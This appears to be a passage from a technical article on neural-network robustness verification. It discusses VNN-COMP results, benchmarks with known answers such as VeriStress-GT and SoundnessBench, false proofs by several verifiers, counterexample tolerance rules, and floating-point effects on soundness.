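Vibecheck came second in both tracks in 2026, its first year in the competition. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, say they built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by instructing an AI model instead of writing the code by hand. Bak is also one of the competition's general chairs, but the organisers ran every tool through the same automated system.

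The tool combines many established techniques, including several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming and CROWN-style optimised slopes. It also has a GPU branch-and-bound solver, which its developers call "maybe new".

In the regular track, Vibecheck settled 3,108 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Of the 56-instance difference, 14 came from the traffic-sign benchmark, 12 from the vision transformer benchmark and 10 from the database benchmark. Because of the rescaling, the 14 traffic-sign instances lowered Vibecheck's score by 38.9 points, while the 10 database instances lowered it by only 5.2.

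On the other open image benchmarks, the two tools settled nearly equal numbers of instances, with 158 and 160 on CIFAR-100, 178 and 177 on TinyImageNet, and 152 each on CORA. Vibecheck relies on many of the same techniques as α,β-CROWN, so the two could easily fail on the same robust images. A verifier with a different kind of relaxation might still prove some of them, so the close results are weak evidence that the remaining instances are beyond any current method.

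## Test problems with known answers, and contradicted verdicts

Counts of proofs in the competition are meaningful only if the proofs are correct, and an unsound verifier can report false ones. If C is the share of inputs with a correct proof and F the share with a false one, the verifier reports a certified accuracy of C + F. The apparent gap is then

A − (C + F) = (A − R) + (R − C) − F.

A false proof therefore narrows the gap by as much as a real one.

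In the earlier example with 1,000 images, PGD and an incomplete verifier left 100 images undecided, and a complete verifier later found counterexamples for 40 of them. A faulty verifier that declared all 100 robust would have reported a certified accuracy of 55%, equal to the attack accuracy, leaving no gap. At least 40 of its proofs would have been false. Comparing its results with PGD's image by image would not have exposed them, because PGD had found no counterexamples for any of the 100 images.

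Ordinary benchmarks give little protection against this. Troxell and colleagues point out that the competition treats an instance as robust if no tool submits a valid counterexample, which assumes that the tools claiming a proof are sound. Problems with known answers don't require that assumption. A verifier has missed a proof if it returns "unknown" on an instance known to be robust, and its proof is wrong if it claims one for an instance known not to be.

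### Networks that are robust by construction

VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues published in May 2026, generates networks together with a mathematical argument that they are robust. It has nine types of construction, including the paired ReLUs described earlier.

Another type, called MEAP (mutually exclusive activation patterns), also uses pairs of ReLUs. For an input x near the original x₀, the two ReLUs in a pair receive

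z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀),

with γ > 0. The two always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The network takes the larger ReLU output in each pair, and the smallest of these values over all pairs is the score of the correct class. Every other class scores 0. The margin is therefore at least γ for every input, or at least the smallest γ if the pairs use different values.

A verifier can easily miss this argument. Suppose γ is 0.1 and each pair depends on its own input coordinate, which can change by up to 1. Then z₁ and z₂ both range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both ReLUs are unstable. Interval arithmetic allows both to output 0, so even for a single pair its lower bound on the margin is 0, which is too low to prove robustness.

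The triangle relaxation handles one pair exactly but fails on two. If r₁ and r₂ are the larger outputs of the first and second pairs, the network computes the smaller of them as r₁ − ReLU(r₁ − r₂). When both equal 0.1, this ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows values up to at least 0.5, so the lower bound on the result is −0.4 or lower. Splitting on the sign of r₁ − r₂ makes the proof succeed, but the test networks have up to 128 pairs.

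The exact-radius construction starts from an arbitrary small ReLU network and uses the exact encoding of Tjeng and colleagues. For each wrong class, a solver finds the smallest change to the input that makes the class's score equal to the correct class's score. The size of the smallest of these changes, r*, is the exact robustness radius. An instance is robust if ε is below r* and non-robust if ε is above it. Troxell and colleagues set ε from 50% to more than 99.9% of r*. The solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so its answer is less certain than the MEAP argument when ε is extremely close to r*.

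### What five verifiers missed

The published test suite has 225 instances. The table gives the number that each verifier proved robust within 600 seconds.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Paired ReLUs | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
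| Constant on the region | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shrinking layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention (two types) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

(The paper's own total for nnenum is 102, three fewer than the sum of its results by type.)

If every instance is robust, no attack can succeed, so A and R are both 100% and the whole gap is R − C. For α,β-CROWN, that gap is 32 instances, or 14.2 percentage points. The other tools' gaps have more than one cause. Tighter bounds would not have helped with 40 of the 65 instances that PyRAT failed to prove, or with 57 of Marabou's 103, because those instances ended in an error or involved a type of network the tool does not support.

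The robustness of the polynomial networks is unproven. Troxell and colleagues searched each allowed region for a point on the decision boundary, starting from 50 random places, and kept the instance if they found none. Like an attack, this search can miss such a point. Without the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT tie at 177 of 203 instances. α,β-CROWN did much better on MEAP and NeuralSAT on the exact-radius networks, so a suite with a different mix would have put one clearly ahead.

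Hardware may also have affected the results. All five tools ran on a server without a graphics processor, whereas α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT usually run on machines that have one. With one, they might have completed proofs for some of the problems on which they timed out.

Troxell and colleagues looked for causes by measuring properties of each instance, such as how loose its interval bounds were and what share of its units were unstable. The input-corner networks have their smallest margin at a corner of the allowed region, so checking the corners is enough to prove them robust. They behave very simply within the region, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out on them as the interval bounds became looser. The share of unstable units had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin depended on only a few input coordinates.

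### Wrong answers that the known labels exposed

Marabou declared robust instances non-robust five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact radius. Such an error doesn't change C, but it lowers the undecided share and can push the upper bound on R below the true R.

They found a more serious error when they set ε above the exact radius, so that every instance had a counterexample. One popular verifier, which the paper doesn't name, declared some of these instances robust. An image is non-robust if any wrong class can win, so the verifier checked the wrong classes in turn, but one of its routines kept only the last result. If an earlier class could beat the correct one and the last could not, the verifier reported the image as robust. The bug, which the developers have since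 fixed, would have raised certified accuracy and narrowed the gap on a benchmark without known answers.

### Counterexamples hidden from PGD

A program that always answered "robust" would score 100% on the 225 VeriStress-GT instances. Every SoundnessBench instance, by contrast, has a deliberately planted counterexample, and some of these are hard for PGD to find. True robust accuracy is therefore 0, and any gap that PGD leaves consists entirely of missed counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench for the competition, drawing on a paper by Xingjian Zhou and colleagues.

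Three tools reported results on its 50 instances in 2025. The last two columns give their benchmark scores under the two checks that *VNN-COMP 2025* applied to counterexamples. The strict check required a counterexample to violate the property when the organisers ran it, and the lenient one allowed an error of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Counterexamples | False proofs | Undecided | Strict score | Lenient score |
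|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 | 36 | 0 |

Under the strict check, NeuralSAT and CORA earned points for false proofs, even though the proposers had stated that every instance has a counterexample, because the scoring relied on submitted counterexamples, not the proposers' answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* says that the organisers will explore using known answers in future.

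None of CORA's 32 undecided instances is a missed proof, so the usual reading of undecided instances as missed proofs can be misleading. α,β-CROWN's perfect score deserves some caution because its own team designed the benchmark.

SoundnessBench returned in 2026 with 60 instances on two networks.

### Logic puzzles and rewritten networks

SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, translates 100 random 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks, much as the hardness proof by Katz and colleagues does. Half of the formulas have a solution, which becomes a counterexample, and the rest have no solution and so no counterexample. The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables.

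In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. For three weaker tools, the known answers separate the two kinds of miss.

| Tool | Proofs missed, of 50 | Counterexamples missed, of 50 | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 41 | 0 | 41% |
| nnenum | 41 | 15 | 56% |
| NNV | 48 | 34 | 82% |

The undecided share equals the share of missed proofs for PyRAT, but is 34 points higher for NNV. These proportions may not hold for image classifiers, since a network that encodes a logic puzzle has little in common with a trained one. A perfect result on SAT ReLU also does not establish that a tool is sound. NeuralSAT and CORA both gave false proofs on SoundnessBench in the same competition.

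ReLUSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, is the tool mentioned earlier that makes more of a network's ReLUs unstable without changing its outputs. It controls only how the network expresses its function. A simple identity shows how this is possible. If a ReLU's input v always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is stable and outputs v. The expression

2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v)

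also equals v, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. At v = 2, the triangle relaxation allows it to be as low as 1.5.

Rewriting the network leaves R unchanged, so if a verifier proves the original instance but not the rewritten one, its R − C has grown only because of how the network is written. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances and PyRAT settled 77. Troxell and colleagues note that ReLUSplitter does not supply the right answer by itself, because each new instance inherits its answer from the original. It can still expose an error when the answer is unknown, because if a tool proves one version and finds a valid counterexample to another, the proof is false.

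### The 19 contradicted proofs on CIFAR-100

On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, at least 19 of NNV's 190 proofs contradict α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. The lenient check penalised NNV exactly 19 times, so a full breakdown is possible.

| α,β-CROWN's result | Instances | Declared robust by NNV | Undecided by NNV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Counterexample | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Undecided | 71 | 71 | 0 |

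With α,β-CROWN's counterexamples as the attack, the empirical robust accuracy A is 85.5%. NNV's reported certified accuracy is 95%, so the gap is −9.5 points. A sound verifier cannot produce a negative gap if the counterexamples are valid. Discarding only the 19 contradicted proofs would lower NNV's certified accuracy to 85.5% and make the gap zero. NNV would then look like a perfect verifier, even though nothing supports its answers on the 71 instances that α,β-CROWN left undecided. Those answers are weak evidence of robustness, because NNV also declared robust about two thirds of the instances with known counterexamples.

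NNV's methods are a likely explanation. Its team lists several methods that aim for full proofs and one, based on conformal prediction, that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Conformal prediction uses a sample of inputs to estimate a range that will contain the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. Adversarial examples can occupy so little of the allowed region that random sampling almost never finds them.

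The team does not state in its description which method NNV used on CIFAR-100, but the running times fit a procedure with a fixed number of samples. All 190 answers took between 74 and 80 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN's proofs took from about 10 seconds to almost a minute or more. If NNV used conformal prediction, its results belong with the probabilistic certificates described at the start, and its 95% is not comparable with α,β-CROWN's 50%.

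The scores depended heavily on the tolerance. Under the strict check, NNV came first, and both tools received full credit on the 19 instances where their verdicts contradict each other. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the 19 penalties left NNV with −1,140 points and a score of 0.

The organisers added the lenient check because they had found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another. If the margin at a counterexample is within 10⁻⁶ of zero, its sign in exact arithmetic is uncertain, and the proof could be the correct answer. Continuing the attack until the margin is clearly negative would usually settle the question.

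The tolerance made an even larger difference for SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and whose developers describe its "robust" answers as unsound. On the safeNLP text classifiers, it declared 816 of 1,080 instances robust. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 and proved only 433 of them robust. The strict check penalised SobolBox for 21 wrong answers and the lenient check for 403. With only the strict check, most of its false "robust" answers would have counted as certified accuracy.

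### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

A tolerance can also create false contradictions. If the rules accept counterexamples slightly outside the allowed input region, a property may hold throughout that region but fail at an accepted point just outside it. The same instance can then have both a correct proof and an accepted counterexample.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran that input through a fixed version of standard software and sorted the result as follows:

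- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample earned full points and could prove another tool's answer wrong.
- If the output met the conditions for a violation only with an error of up to 10⁻⁴, the counterexample also earned full points but could not be used against another tool.

This rule protects correct proofs from borderline counterexamples. But two contradictory answers can both earn points, and a false proof isn't penalized if every counterexample to it is borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also has rounding errors, so the rule makes borderline results reproducible without showing which answer is mathematically correct.

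### ACT's 200 proofs on vision transformers

No tool found a counterexample in the vision-transformer results mentioned earlier, where ACT claimed 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN claimed 123, so there was nothing to test with the new rule.

The proposers' filter makes ACT's claim hard to check. It removed the images for which PGD found adversarial examples, so nearly all the remaining instances may be robust. If all of them are, a perfect verifier and a program that always answers "robust" would both score 200 out of 200. The proposers warn in their description that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

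ACT's result could be a real advance. Transformers contain operations that ReLU networks lack, such as products of two varying quantities, and a better way of bounding them could produce many new proofs. On the attention networks in VeriStress-GT, some verifiers proved every instance and others proved none, so large differences between tools are not unusual for this kind of network. The ACT team also says the tool checks its bounds against sampled runs of the network to detect errors, but its description of ACT gives no explanation of the result specific to transformers.

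ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt these 200 proofs but does not show that any of them is false. The team did not enter ACT on SoundnessBench, which could have provided evidence either way. A simple test would be to run ACT on the images that the filter removed because PGD had broken them, since a proof for any of them would be false. The vision transformers with planted counterexamples in the SoundnessBench paper would provide a second test. Passing both would make the extra 77 proofs more credible, but would not confirm each one.

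### Proofs about a network that no computer runs

Theoretical soundness, as Szász and colleagues call it, covers only the exact mathematical function. Practical soundness requires the proof to hold for the network as a computer actually runs it. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a network's margin is

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ − 0.5,

which is exactly 0.5. Standard double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer works from left to right and rounds down, it gets 2⁵³ for the first sum and −0.5 for the margin, so the wrong class wins. If it subtracts the two large numbers first, it gets the correct 0.5.

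A verifier that subtracts the large numbers first therefore obtains a correct bound of 0.5 on the exact margin, while the network fails on a machine that uses the other order. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier's answer is already exact. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order between runs, so one input can have several outputs.

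Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks with hidden switches that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change the network's behaviour in a chosen environment, for instance by swapping its classes. None of the verifiers they tested correctly bounded the outputs of the deployed networks. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary at random, and they argue that building one would take much more computation. Soundness may be easier to achieve with fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error.

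The gap is harder to interpret because A and C describe slightly different functions. PGD attacks the network as the computer runs it, with rounding, while the proof covers the network in exact arithmetic, so the same input can have both a valid proof and a working attack. On ordinary networks, this should matter only for inputs whose smallest margin is close to zero, because rounding errors are normally tiny. A network built to exploit rounding could have a certified accuracy near 100% and still fail on most inputs once deployed.

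### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim of robustness usually comes with no evidence, so readers have to trust the verifier's code. Several research groups are working on verifiers that output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

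For the earlier two-ReLU network, a checkable proof could list the two cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, with inequalities showing that the margin is at least 0.1 in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole region, that each inequality is valid, and that each bound is positive. It would not have to find the cases or the inequalities, and it could do the arithmetic with exact fractions. But the proof gets longer as the number of cases grows, so a long branch-and-bound run could produce a very large file.

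Checked proofs would remove F from the reported certified accuracy if the checker is correct. The check would have caught the bug that Troxell and colleagues found, because a complete proof needs a positive bound for every wrong class. It would also reject a conformal-prediction result, and ACT's 200 claims could be checked individually without waiting for a stronger attack. But a checked proof about exact arithmetic would not cover the rounding errors that Szász and colleagues exploited unless it also modelled the computer's arithmetic. Checking proofs also would not reduce the number of undecided inputs, since the verifier must find a proof before anyone can check it.
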